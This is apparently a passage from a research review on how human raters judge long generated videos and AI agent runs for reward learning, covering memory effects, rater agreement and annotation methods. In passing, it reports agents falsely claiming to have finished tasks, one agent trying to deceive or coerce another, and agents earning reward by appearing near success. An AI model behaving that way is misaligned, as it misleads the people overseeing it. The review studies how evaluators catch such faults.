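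Letting people replay the videos is the most direct way to separate the two explanations. Bewley and Lecue showed participants two short videos side by side, playing in a loop, with no time limit. They hoped this would partly counteract the peak-end rule, because people could review any part as often as they liked. They also expected the side-by-side display to prevent errors from seeing one video before the other. That seems right, but the order of events within each video could still affect judgments on the first viewing.

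They were more worried that raters might judge what they expect the agent to do next, or what it nearly did, instead of what the video shows. Replay can't solve this problem, because someone who watches the car approach the wall ten times will only become more certain that it's about to crash.

The two explanations are easy to tell apart when an agent deletes a user's file. Suppose the agent deletes it at step 10 or step 90 of a 100-step run, and either restores it before the end or doesn't. A forgetful rater penalises the deletion at step 90 more, whether or not the file is restored, while a rater who cares about the outcome penalises a missing file about equally in both positions. If raters do some of each, their ratings will depend on both the step number and whether the file was restored, and the sizes of these two effects indicate how much each explanation contributes. A cautious rater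 may still mark down a deletion that the agent repaired, because it was risky, but that penalty shouldn't depend much on the step number.

### What a designer should correct

If both effects are present, the score behind a rater's choice looks something like

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\, r_t + V(s_T)$$

where $w_t$ describes memory and $V$ describes expectations. The designer wants $r$. A plain sum has nowhere to put the other two, so they end up in the reward function.

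**If the extra weight is a memory error**, the designer should include $w_t$ when fitting the reward function and leave it out when training the agent. In the two-run example, a model that includes the weights 0.05 and 0.35 recovers the correct values of −2 and −1. But it can't recover information that the rater never gave. With the weights rescaled to average 1, a lab would need roughly 90 comparisons with a flawless run to have an 80% chance of detecting the early mistake, compared with about a dozen if the rater weighted everything equally. Helping raters remember is therefore better than correcting for their forgetting afterwards.

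If raters care about the final state, the designer should put that information in $V$ and train the agent on $r$ alone, because reinforcement learning already works out which states lead to later rewards. If $r$ also includes the value of promising states, the agent can earn reward for appearing close to success. A chess agent might spend the game trying to capture queens, and a software agent might repeatedly set up tests it never passes.

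If people just prefer a good ending, the extra weight they give it belongs in the objective. A developer of generated films would then have to score the whole film, because a reward that depends only on the current frame can't represent a preference about order.

Correcting for the wrong cause can be as harmful as not correcting. Suppose a rater with an excellent memory sensibly scores a minor early slip −1 and a broken final program −2. A designer who assumes the rater's memory fades would divide these scores by 0.05 and 0.35. The slip then becomes −20 and the broken program −5.7, so the agent learns to avoid small early slips even if the final program doesn't work.

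The designer can reduce this risk by estimating the memory weights from pairs in which the final state is the same and only the position of a mistake differs. $V$ cancels out in these pairs, so its effect can't be mistaken for forgetting. For agent runs, the designer could take one finished repair and prepare two records that reach it, one with a detour near the start and one with the same detour near the end. If raters prefer the record with the early detour, and the preference weakens when they can reread the records, memory is the likely cause.

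## How are preferences collected for generated video?

Most human judgments used to train video generators are of clips about five seconds long. For *GenRM-Flow* (2026), 40 trained raters watched pairs of 5-second clips generated from the same prompt and chose the one with better overall motion. The researchers removed judgments where the raters disagreed too much, balanced the mix of prompts and generators, and kept 84,597 pairs.

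*FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used even shorter clips. The 29,348 generated videos in its training set have a median length of 3.3 seconds, and most last between 1 and 6 seconds. The videos came from two collections of human feedback, but Zhang and colleagues had AI models rescore them using checklists. They had people rate only the 250 videos in a separate test set.

*WorldReward* (2026) probably has the longest videos of the large training sets discussed here. It contains 50,000 pairs of videos that simulate a camera moving through a scene. The videos in its test set last about 12 seconds, and the training videos are cut into shorter chunks. So the videos in all these sets are much shorter than the minute-long ones developers now use to compare their generators.

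One reason the clips are short is that most generators made videos of only 5 to 10 seconds when Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote *Reward Forcing*. Another is that longer videos take longer to watch. Watching every pair in GenRM-Flow once takes 235 hours, and with 60-second videos it would take 2,820 hours, not counting the time spent deciding.

Preferences about short clips still influence the training of long-video generators. Lu and colleagues trained a generator that can keep extending a video. To increase movement, they gave more weight to training samples that scored well on VideoAlign, a reward function fitted to human feedback. These samples were 5 seconds long, so the reward function could favour movement but could not penalise a face that changes after half a minute.

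### What counts as a preference

Raters often judge several qualities of a video separately. In its survey of the field, *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes VideoReward, a large set of human preferences with separate judgments of visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matches the prompt.

Some preferences in these datasets are calculated from scores for individual videos or assigned by the researchers. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had five professional raters score each video from 1 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent") on visual quality, motion and how well it matched the prompt. A fixed rule added up the scores, counting motion and prompt match double, and the video with the higher total won. A difference of one point or less was a tie, so a one-point advantage in visual quality could not decide a pair by itself. In 17,000 of the 64,390 pairs, the researchers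 chose the winner without using raters. They ranked real footage above generated video, and videos generated in many steps above blurrier ones generated in a few.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, also turned ratings into preferences. Fifteen raters scored about 1,400 videos from 1 to 5 for reasoning, consistency over time and beauty. The researchers weighted these scores 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to derive about 6,000 preference pairs. The pairs therefore reflect the researchers' judgment of how much a break in consistency matters compared with a beautiful picture, which may differ from the raters' judgment.

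In *WorldJen* (2026), seven people chose between pairs of videos, casting 2,696 votes on 750 pairs. They could not declare a tie, but they said whether the winner was slightly, clearly or much better. The study's Bradley–Terry ranking ignores how much better the winner was.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) collected both comparisons and single ratings. When the ratings clearly favoured one video and the comparison favoured the other, the researchers followed the ratings, since the annotator may simply have clicked on the wrong side in the comparison. This rule is compatible with Naderi and Cutler's finding that comparisons are better at separating videos of similar quality, because it applies only when the ratings are clearly different.

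### Watching a minute or more

Researchers show people longer videos when comparing finished generators, but these studies are much smaller than the training sets. In *Prospective Forcing* (2026), 59 participants made 295 comparisons of 30-second videos. In *Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation* (2026), each of 31 participants viewed 25 sets of 30-second videos and 15 sets of 60-second ones. Even with two videos in each set, that is 55 minutes of video, which would not fit in one of ITU's half-hour sessions. Participants could skip back and forth, so some may have watched much less.

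*Echo-Infinity* (2026) required people to watch 30-second videos in full, but only 60 seconds of each 240-second video, so two raters of a longer video can disagree because one of them never saw the fault.

*What Helps Denoising Can Hurt Memory* (2026) avoids this problem by showing every rater the same three 5-second excerpts, from the beginning, middle and end of each 60- or 120-second video. But if a 5-second fault is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 60-second video, raters have only about a 36% chance of seeing any of it. The excerpts are better at catching gradual deterioration, which usually continues to the end. Only five people took part in the study, and each of its three comparisons of 60-second videos used 18 pairs.

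Many of these studies ask separately about consistency over the whole video. *Streaming Autoregressive Video Generation via Diagonal Distillation* (2026) did so with 93 participants and videos of up to 45 seconds. *Memento* (2026) asked ten people whether characters and settings stayed the same from shot to shot. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) asked separately about colour, background and subject, so a developer can see what changed.

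People may find consistency harder to judge than overall quality. For *RECAP-Forcing* (2026), nine participants compared videos side by side and could answer "hard to say". In comparisons with three of the four competing generators, they gave this answer in 28 of 162 judgments of consistency (17%) but only 10 of 162 judgments of overall quality (6%). This might be because raters have to connect distant moments to judge consistency. But 15 of the 28 answers came from comparisons with a single competitor, so those two generators may have been about equally consistent.

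### How far raters agree

The way researchers ask for a judgment affects how often raters agree. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had the same five raters label a subset of their videos in two ways. The raters agreed 77% of the time (kappa 0.49) when deciding whether a single video passed or failed, but only 55% of the time (kappa 0.35) when comparing two videos. Lian and colleagues attributed the lower agreement to pairs of similar quality, where raters still have to pick one.

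*NarrLV* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines how well video generators tell a story. Three raters compared each of 600 pairs of videos on whether the right setting and objects appeared, whether the events in the prompt happened, and whether one event led into the next. The raters were graduate students in computer vision whom Feng and colleagues trained for the task.

Raters took about 3 to 6 minutes per video, although most of the generators made clips of only 5 to 12 seconds. For those clips, rating took at least 15 times as long as playback. The time must have depended mostly on the questions, unlike in Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments.

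All three raters gave the same answer for 158 pairs on setting and objects, 226 on events and 218 on transitions. If they had three answers to choose from, these counts imply a kappa of at most 0.20, 0.32 and 0.30. Agreement is low on all three questions, but it is no lower on events and transitions, the two that concern change over time, so those two don't seem especially unreliable, at least in short clips.

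Lian and colleagues also cite figures from two earlier datasets, VideoScore and VisionReward. The results together look like a ranking of answer formats:

| What raters did | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answered a yes-or-no checklist (VisionReward) | About 89% |
| Scored videos from 1 to 3, which a rule turned into preferences (Cheng and colleagues) | Kappa 0.68 |
| Passed or failed one video (Lian and colleagues) | 77%, kappa 0.49 |
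| Compared two videos (Lian and colleagues) | 55%, kappa 0.35 |
| Compared two videos on three story questions (Feng and colleagues) | Kappa at most 0.20 to 0.32 |
| Used a graded scale, in one trial (VideoScore) | Kappa below 0.1 |

But the order is misleading because the studies differ in much more than format. The 89% agreement for checklists is not corrected for chance. If half of all answers were "yes", it would correspond to a kappa of 0.78. If 90% of the answers were the same, which is plausible for a list of rare faults, kappa would be 0.39.

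Cheng and colleagues' raters first rated 200 pairs independently and discussed their disagreements, repeating this until agreement stopped changing. The researchers then measured a kappa of 0.68 on 1,000 other pairs. This is the agreement a small team reached after learning a common standard. Untrained people might agree less, and most viewers might not share the team's standard. The researchers also discarded pairs with badly distorted videos and pairs in which neither video was acceptable on all three qualities, which changes how hard the remaining pairs are to judge.

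The very low figure for VideoScore may be partly due to how the statistic is calculated. The standard form of kappa for several raters treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. Raters who usually differ by one grade can therefore have a kappa near zero and still produce a useful average.

Lian and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence on formats because the same raters made both pass-or-fail judgments and comparisons. The raw agreement percentages exaggerate the difference between the formats, because chance agreement, calculated from kappa, was about 55% for pass-or-fail judgments and 30% for comparisons. Pass-or-fail judgments still had higher agreement after correcting for chance.

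But a pass-or-fail label contains less information, because it doesn't show which of two good videos is better. Lian and colleagues worked around this by pairing videos that passed with videos that failed, even if their prompts were different, and by treating two passes as a tie. They recommend such ties only for qualities on which all passing videos are equally good. Having five fingers on a hand is one such quality, but following the prompt isn't, because one passing video may follow it more closely than another. So higher agreement alone doesn't make pass-or-fail labels the better format for reward learning.

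The table doesn't show how much people agree about minute-long videos. The small studies of long videos mainly report how often each generator won, and a generator can win 75% of comparisons whether or not two people who see the same pair tend to agree.

### Faults that appear only over time

Many generators make a long video in pieces, starting each piece from what they have already generated, so small errors build up. *LongForcing* (2026) describes how the picture deteriorates, movement becomes inconsistent and objects gradually lose their identity. Researchers call this drift.

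Let $\tau$ be the time at which drift first becomes noticeable. If raters see the first $H_2$ seconds of a video instead of the first $H_1$, the share of videos in which they can newly notice drift is

$$P(\tau \le H_2) - P(\tau \le H_1) = P(H_1 < \tau \le H_2)$$

Suppose 10% of a generator's videos drift within 5 seconds and 70% within a minute. Then 60% of the videos have a fault that doesn't appear in the first 5 seconds.

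Taking clips from random points in the video would catch some of this drift, but not all of it. *LongForcing* proves that two generators can produce the same mix of short clips but never produce the same long video. Suppose one generator always brings a character back in the same coat after ten seconds off screen, and another always changes the colour. If both use each colour equally often, raters can't tell them apart from 5-second clips, however many they watch. The proof concerns the windows of video used in training, but the same reasoning applies to clips shown to raters.

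Lu and colleagues describe generators that keep referring back to their first frames to prevent drift. These generators may copy the opening, so that little moves, or suddenly flash back to it. A rater asked only about consistency might favor a nearly frozen video, so *Prospective Forcing* also asks raters which video has better dynamics.

Videos with several shots can become inconsistent at the cuts. *MSBench* (2026) checks whether objects, backgrounds and faces stay the same from one shot to the next, except for changes explained by the script or a new camera angle. Objects can also vanish. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which even strong generators failed at object permanence, the rule that things continue to exist while out of sight.

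A story can also break down while every shot looks fine. Feng and colleagues used an AI model to check which events from a prompt appeared in the video. The number that appeared barely rose as prompts asked for more events, up to six, and the team advised against asking for more than two. *PersonaShot* (2026) compared 12 generators and found almost no correlation between scores for emotional expression and scores for shot sequencing (−0.07), though with so few generators, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible.

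People can notice some of these faults even when reward functions miss them. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests reward functions on pairs of videos that differ in only one property. When one video's frames were out of order, people chose correctly every time, while the best reward function was right 60.8% of the time. The researchers argue that ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once, so high overall accuracy can hide such a failure. Scrambled frames are unusually obvious, though, so people might still miss a subtler fault such as a changed coat.

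### Does it matter when the fault occurs?

None of the studies discussed here shows people the same fault early in one generated video and late in another, so we have no direct measurement of how a fault's position affects preferences. *What Helps Denoising Can Hurt Memory* comes closest, because its excerpts show raters the beginning, middle and end for equal lengths of time. But raters judge consistency against the video's own opening, so a video in which a character's face is misshapen from the first frame can still be perfectly consistent.

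The half-grade recency effect seen in television probably applies best to faults that look like picture damage, such as flicker or blur. Even for these faults, the size of the effect could differ when the two videos show different scenes.

Drift makes a recency effect hard to detect in ordinary preference data. Drift usually gets worse as the video continues, so the worst moment tends to be the last. If raters dislike drift, we can't tell whether they are reacting to how bad it is or to the fact that it comes at the end. A recency effect would give a generator that prevents drift a larger advantage than its better picture deserves. But a rater who expects the video to continue has a good reason to care about its final state, since the next minute will probably be worse.

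Content faults also differ from picture damage in how long they last. If a character's coat changes from red to blue at 20 seconds and stays blue until the end of a one-minute video, the fault could be the moment of the change or the 40 seconds that follow. We can't infer which of these a rater would count from the finding that viewers neglect duration.

Television viewers who forget the first ten seconds of a clip forgive the damage in them, but forgetting the start of a generated video may hide such faults near the end. A viewer who has forgotten the first ten seconds may not realise that the coat was ever red, and so will miss its later change of colour.

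## How well do people judge agent runs and long transcripts?

Transcripts take much longer to get through than long videos, and flaws in an agent's reasoning are harder to spot than visual errors, such as a coat that changes colour. Transcripts should be easier to judge in one respect, because people can scroll back and reread what they have forgotten. People mostly agree on whether a run succeeded, but they often disagree on where it went wrong and on whether one agent manipulated another.

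### From ten minutes to two hours

The shortest review times are from *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes checking each of 225 agent runs for hallucinations, meaning claims or actions that the evidence in the run did not support. In these runs, AI agents answered questions about industrial equipment, such as whether the water flow in a chiller looked abnormal.

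In *Counsel*, three professional annotators, each with more than ten years' experience in data science, took about 20 minutes to annotate a customer-service run and 30 for a data-analysis run. Annotating a transcript took 10 to 40 minutes in *Inter-Agent Influence*, a study in which one AI agent tried to persuade, deceive or coerce another.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer times. Professional annotators recorded themselves doing desktop tasks with a median of 121 steps, such as designing a logo in two graphics programs. A first review of each recording took 1 hour 42 minutes, and a second stage took another 1 hour 12 minutes. The 850 recordings last under 12 minutes on average, so the first review took almost nine times as long as watching the recording once.

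The time a judgment takes depends as much on what annotators are asked as on the length of the run. Counsel's annotators only judged whether an AI model had been right to flag certain steps as suspicious. The researchers left out runs without flags, since annotators would have had to look for errors themselves, which is more cumbersome. They cite earlier work in which people took about two hours per run on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks.

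In AgentHorizon, reviewers also checked each recording against a slightly different instruction that the recording was not supposed to satisfy. This check took 15 minutes per recording, a seventh as long as the first review.

The number of messages is a poor guide to reading time. In three of the five settings in Inter-Agent Influence, the agents exchanged at most eight messages. But a careful reader may also have to check the scenario's documents, which included a data-protection policy, because a claim that contradicted them counted as false.

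At 20 minutes per run, the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots in 2017 would take 467 hours.

### Did the run succeed?

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether people agree on which agent runs succeeded. Nine graduate students judged 931 runs of AI agents operating Android phones, with two to four students judging each run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time. Since 52.8% of the runs succeeded, chance agreement was about 50%, which gives a kappa of about 0.77.

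This can be turned into a rough error rate. Suppose each rater gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of agreement is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

An agreement rate of $A = 0.884$ implies that each rater's error rate $e$ is about 6%, if raters make mistakes independently. The reward-learning formula from 2017 allows for 5% wrong answers, which is about right for these judgments. The true error rate is higher if raters share mistakes. For example, two students might both believe an agent that falsely claims to have finished.

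In *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate students in AI judged runs in which agents operated a desktop computer. For three of the agents, a second student independently judged 30% of the runs. Agreement on whether the agent had completed the whole task was 97.7%, 89.2% and 98.6%, with kappas of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.86.

These figures may contain an error. For two of the three agents, the percentages are identical to those in a separate comparison between people and an AI judge, so the researchers may have put the same numbers in both tables. The third agent almost always failed. Its kappa implies that chance agreement was about 90%, so the result depends on a handful of successful runs. The mobile study is therefore better evidence that people agree on whether a run succeeded.

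AgentHorizon gives a reason for caution about longer tasks. The annotators who made its 850 recordings were trying to follow their instructions, yet reviewers raised concerns about many of the recordings. Lù and colleagues eventually dropped 327 (38%) as examples of success because they couldn't resolve the concerns. An unresolved concern doesn't prove that the annotator failed, and they did not measure agreement between independent raters. But the number of unresolved concerns suggests that people find it harder to tell whether a run succeeded when the instructions are detailed.

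The difficulty also depends on whether the last screen shows the result. On the mobile runs, AI judges that saw only the final screen and a list of its elements were right 76% to 84% of the time. In AgentHorizon, an AI judge with only the instruction and the final screenshot did no better than chance. In one of its recordings, somebody draws a pentagon instead of the requested triangle, then recolours and exports it correctly. The final design looks finished, and the mistake is easy to miss without comparing the shape with the instruction.

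An agent can also achieve its goal but do harm along the way, for instance by posting an update to the whole company instead of one team. Two raters asked only whether the update went out can agree and both miss the harm.

### Where did it go wrong?

For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science to find the cause of failed agent runs. The runs averaged 156 steps and came from five collections of tasks, including software repair, travel planning and web browsing. For each run, a student named the responsible agent or role and the first step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired.

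In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly hotel price for the price of two nights. The students placed this error at step 73. Later checks kept the wrong figure, as did a correction to another part of the budget.

At least two students labelled each of 294 runs, which gave 310 pairs of labels to compare. The two students chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and came within five steps of each other in 50.3%. Their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of pairs.

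Only about 12% of pairs fell between those two groups, so raters usually chose either nearly the same place or a completely different one. Averaging their answers would therefore be a mistake. If one rater blames step 30 and another step 90, the average is step 60, where the agent may have done nothing wrong.

The students did much better than chance. Two people picking steps at random from a 156-step run would choose the same step less than 1% of the time and steps more than 20 apart about three quarters of the time. The kappa for exact steps is therefore about 0.40, or somewhat lower if people tend to favor certain steps, such as the initial plan.

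If each student finds the right step with probability $q$, and two students rarely pick the same wrong step, then they agree exactly with probability of about $q^2$. This makes $q$ about 63%, so a reward function trained on one student's labels would penalise the wrong step in more than a third of the runs.

People can see that a run failed without seeing why, because the effects of an error often appear long after the error itself. In Hu and colleagues' runs, the median delay was 17 steps. In 60% of the 602 failures where the error became visible, it did so only at the final step. One agent failed to open a customer's order history at step 3 and kept building on this mistake. The mistake became apparent at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had placed the order.

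Hu and colleagues could trace such errors because they had a reference record of the correct value at every step, a record that raters of ordinary agent runs don't have.

### Claims, links and social conduct

Readers can only spot some mistakes by connecting several steps. Badave and colleagues sorted hallucinations into five types and compared each human reviewer's labels with an AI judge's. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.60 and 0.66 for the three types with more obvious signs, such as skipping a required step, but 0.21 for conclusions that don't follow from earlier reasoning and 0.18 for references to earlier results that don't exist.

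Since each run had only one human reviewer, these figures don't show how much people agree with each other. The AI judge may be bad at connecting steps. References to missing results were also rare. The person and the AI judge both found such a reference in 3 runs, and only one of them did in 21 others. They agreed on 91% of runs, but in almost all of those neither had found one.

In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this pattern when four people and an AI judge graded 128 iPhone runs against checklists. The people and the AI judge agreed on all 27 items about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but disagreed on 15% of the items about whether it had reported the right answer.

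Agreement was lower still on social conduct. In Inter-Agent Influence, pairs of people checked an AI scorer's findings, and on one part of the task they agreed 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. By the formula used for the mobile runs, 68% agreement corresponds to each rater being wrong 20% of the time, four times the error rate that the 2017 formula allows for.

"Wrong" may not be the right word here, because two careful readers may disagree about whether a message applies pressure or just makes a strong argument.

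| Question | Study | Raters and runs | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the run succeed? | Wang and colleagues | 9 students, 931 runs | 88% | About 0.77 |
| Did the run succeed? | Hu and colleagues | 10 students, 30% of three agents' runs | 89% to 99% | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Is this flagged error real and well explained? | *Counsel* | 3 professionals, 15 runs | Not given | 0.78 |
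| Which agent was responsible? | Zhang and colleagues | 22 students, 294 runs | 66% | About 0.43 to 0.60 |
| At which step did the failure begin? | Zhang and colleagues | 22 students, 294 runs | 40% | About 0.40 |
| Is this finding about social conduct right? | *Inter-Agent Influence* | Pairs of raters | 68% | 0.27 |

The figure for Counsel is Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters. The range for the responsible agent is an estimate. Always naming the agent most often responsible in each collection of tasks would match the final labels 40% of the time, which puts chance agreement between 16% and 40%.

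The raters in the table all judged one run at a time, but reward learning usually has people choose the better of two runs. In Lian and colleagues' video experiment, the same raters agreed with each other less when they compared two videos than when they passed or failed each one. People may likewise agree that two software repairs work but disagree about which is better.

### Is it the question, the task or the rater?

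Raw percentages exaggerate the gap between judging success and finding a cause, because success has only two possible answers while a cause can lie at any of 156 steps. The raw figures are 88% for success and 40% for cause. Corrected for chance, they are about 0.77 and 0.40, which is still a large gap. Chance may explain most of the difference between the results for identifying the responsible agent and those for identifying the exact step.

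The mobile, computer-use and root-cause studies all relied on graduate students, so the raters' expertise doesn't explain the gap. Expertise could help explain Counsel's high agreement, since its annotators were experienced professionals who practised on sample runs and discussed their disagreements beforehand.

Run length is harder to rule out. Hu and colleagues' agents could take up to 150 steps, and raters still agreed on success, so a long run doesn't by itself make people disagree. But the tasks also differed. The cleanest test would ask the same people both questions about the same runs. Hu and colleagues asked raters to mark the step where each failure began, but published agreement figures only for success.

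The students in Zhang and colleagues' study may also have understood "decisive" differently from one another. If an agent makes a vague plan at step 10 and a wrong purchase at step 60, one reader may blame the plan and another the purchase. Other researchers define the cause as the point at which failure becomes inevitable, which could be a different step from either. A clearer definition might therefore raise agreement even if nobody read more carefully. Confusion between neighbouring steps explains little of the disagreement, though, since counting answers within five steps as a match raises agreement by only ten percentage points.

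Counsel's alpha of 0.78 is probably due in part to its annotators checking steps that an AI had already flagged, which is easier than finding problems themselves. They all saw the same flagged steps, so they couldn't disagree about where to look. Raters in Inter-Agent Influence also checked an AI's findings, but they agreed much less. One likely reason is that judging manipulation takes more interpretation than judging whether a customer-service agent followed the refund policy. Differences in training may be another. Counsel's figure also comes from just 15 runs, so it could easily change with a larger sample.

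### Reading instead of watching

Someone reading a transcript chooses how long to spend on each step, whereas someone watching a film spends the same time on every second of it. A reader's attention can therefore be very uneven even before memory has any effect. They may study a suspicious command for five minutes and then skip the next 40 steps. In a reward model with a weight for each moment, a skipped step has a weight of zero, however well the reader remembers the rest.

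Skipping parts of an agent run is risky because the cause of a failure is often far from the end. In LongRCA Bench, the median distance between the cause and the end of the run was 48 steps. A rater who read only the last 48 steps closely would miss the cause in about half of the runs, and one who read the last 100 would still miss it in 28%.

Rereading should reduce any recency effect that comes from forgetting. The time AgentHorizon's reviewers took suggests they stopped and went back often, although they may have spent some of it writing up their findings. But people may still weigh a record unevenly when they can see all of it. Varey and Kahneman's readers had every discomfort rating in front of them and still mostly ignored duration. Mock jurors who read evidence piece by piece also gave later evidence more weight.

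Readers can also go through a transcript out of order. Someone might read the agent's final report first, then look for confirmation in the steps. The end of the run would then form the reader's first impression, so a primacy effect would give it extra weight, as a recency effect does for the end of a film. This could be a serious problem when the final report is false, as it was in the run with the order history.

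Raters also often know the outcome before they start. Zhang and colleagues' students knew that every run had failed and were looking for the cause. They had the official result, and AI-written summaries to help them navigate. A rater who doesn't know the outcome may judge the same steps more charitably.

The format determines what raters can see. A screen recording, for example, can leave out commands that the agent ran in the background. Hu and colleagues report that GPT 5.5 scored 85% on one computer-use benchmark when an AI judge read the command output as well as the screenshots, compared with an official score of 45%. Only part of that gap can come from what the judge saw, because the two scores use different rules, and the higher one counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Wang and colleagues let their students play a run as a video or go through it screenshot by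 screenshot, but did not report whether the two formats led to different verdicts.

### Does the position of a mistake matter?

The mistakes in these runs occurred naturally, and none of the researchers moved one to another position to see whether the verdict changed. These studies therefore don't measure whether the half-grade recency effect found with television also occurs with agent runs. The effect could be smaller because people can reread, or larger because they skip parts.

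Badave and colleagues recorded where reviewers found hallucinations. The number rose from 36 in the first subtask to 63 in the third, then fell steadily to 9 in the eighth. They suggest that the risk rises as information accumulates and falls as the remaining work narrows. But the number could also have fallen because fewer runs reached the later subtasks, or because reviewers read those subtasks less carefully. To separate these explanations, one would need to know how many runs reached each subtask and, ideally, plant known errors at different points.

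Zhang and colleagues' existing labels could provide a clue with less work. When two students disagreed, experts went back to the run to decide what caused the failure. If the overruled students usually chose a later step than the experts did, this would suggest that readers tend to blame what they saw most recently. It could also mean that the students noticed the symptom and stopped looking for the cause, which would be a different problem from forgetting.

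### Turn by turn or all at once

Researchers faced a similar choice with chatbots, where people can rate each reply or the whole conversation. In 2022, Smith and colleagues compared five ways of having crowdworkers evaluate chatbots, some turn by turn and others over whole conversations. They found that the best method depended on the chatbots being compared.

Jang and colleagues compared two versions of an AI judge for agent runs. One read the whole run. The other looked at each step separately and counted a checklist item as done if any single step seemed to show it. Across 1,094 items, the step-by-step version wrongly passed 188 and the whole-run version 79. The step-by-step version also agreed less with people on whether the task had succeeded, with a kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.77 for the whole-run version.

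Much of this leniency probably comes from the rule for combining the steps. It counts each item at its best moment, so an agent that adds the right product to a basket and later removes it still gets credit. Letting later steps cancel earlier ones would avoid this, but it would require a judge who knows which steps are related.

Judges who can't see what follows a step can also be too harsh on it. The AI judges in Counsel saw each run only up to the step they were assessing, while the human annotators saw the whole run. In one data-analysis run, the AI judge flagged an intermediate step as an error, but the annotator, who could see the later steps, marked it as reasonable. Annotators rejected outright about 12% of even the best judge's flags. Some of those flags may have been mistakes unrelated to the hidden steps, so the 12% doesn't measure how much hiding the rest of the run harms the judgments.

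## Which ways of collecting judgments reduce these errors, and at what cost?

A rater who judges one step at a time has little to remember, but may miss how a later step changes the meaning of an earlier one. Most remedies likewise reduce one error but introduce another, and nearly all take more of the raters' time.

### Rating segments and combining them

In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of 5-second generated videos second by second. They made both videos in a pair from the same real clip, adding noise to it twice and having the generator remove the noise from each copy. The two videos show the same movement and differ only in detail, so a rater can compare them at matching seconds.

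In over 60% of the pairs, each video won at least one second. A single verdict on such a pair also rewards the winner's bad seconds. Wu and colleagues avoided this in their version of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_f l_f\, \Delta_f\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The label $l_f$ is 1 if the first video won second $f$ and −1 if the other did, and $\Delta_f$ is how far training has shifted the generator towards the first video in that second. The rule for combining seconds is still a plain sum, but each second has its own verdict.

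Labelling 10,000 pairs second by second took about as long as labelling 30,000 whole pairs, so giving five small verdicts took roughly three times as long as giving one. For the same labelling time, the segment labels produced better videos, scoring 0.376 on an automatic measure of visual quality compared with 0.341. When Wu and colleagues reduced the five verdicts to one by majority vote, the score fell to 0.342. The whole-clip verdicts were apparently no worse than these combined verdicts, and segments helped because they showed where the fault was. This makes sense for 5-second clips, which are too short for annotators to forget. The result doesn't show that segments would correct memory errors in a one-minute video.

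The steps of two agent runs rarely match, so a rater would have to grade each segment separately, and the developer would have to choose a rule for combining the grades. If six segments get grades of 4, 4, 1, 4, 4 and 4, the run scores 3.5 if the rule takes the average and 1 if it takes the lowest grade. Stating the rule makes the choice visible, but the developer rather than the raters now decides how much a bad segment counts.

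### Marking faults first and scoring afterwards

People who evaluate translations often mark the errors before they give a score. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), raters mark each error as minor or major, then rate the whole text with their marks still visible. This took 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 when raters also classified every error by type.

The overall score is still useful alongside the marks. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) planted nonsense in some translations, such as the words "squirrels are never" in a sentence about a postponed meeting. Translators working without AI help scored the damaged version below the original in 86% of cases, but marked the nonsense in only 56%. People evidently lower a score for faults they don't mark, so a score calculated from the marks alone would miss many of them.

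The translations averaged 18 words, short enough to remember easily. It is unknown whether marking prevents a recency effect in a long video or agent run. The closest evidence comes from slider ratings of half-minute television clips. Marking could also make viewers focus on finding faults and lose track of the story.

### Checklists and reasons

With a checklist, raters don't have to invent their own weights. Similarly, translation researchers calculate a score from marked errors, usually subtracting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Five clumsy phrases then lower the score as much as one sentence with its meaning reversed. For agent runs, this kind of scoring needs an exception for serious harm, so that tidy code can't offset deleting a user's files.

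The formula did not make translators much more consistent. Without AI help, the correlation between two raters was 0.33 for calculated scores and 0.38 for scores they gave directly. Checklists for generated video have produced high raw agreement, but raters can agree on every listed item and still miss faults that aren't on the list. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), people who reviewed transcripts of a food-ordering agent found 23 separate defects in one batch and added seven new patterns to their list of known problems. Ending a checklist with an open question about what else went wrong would let raters report unlisted faults.

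Asking raters for reasons might also help. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, raters compared 350 pairs of robot routes and ticked reasons for each choice, such as a shorter path or a safer distance from obstacles. With the learned reward at its lower setting, robots reached the goal 67% of the time when the reward model learned to predict only the choices, and 73% when it also learned to predict the reasons.

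A penalty on large or jumpy rewards, which requires nothing from the raters, did slightly better at 75%, and combining it with reasons reached 78%. At the higher setting, the penalty alone reached 82%, and adding reasons lowered that to 73%. Reasons therefore provide some information, but the penalty may be able to replace part of it.

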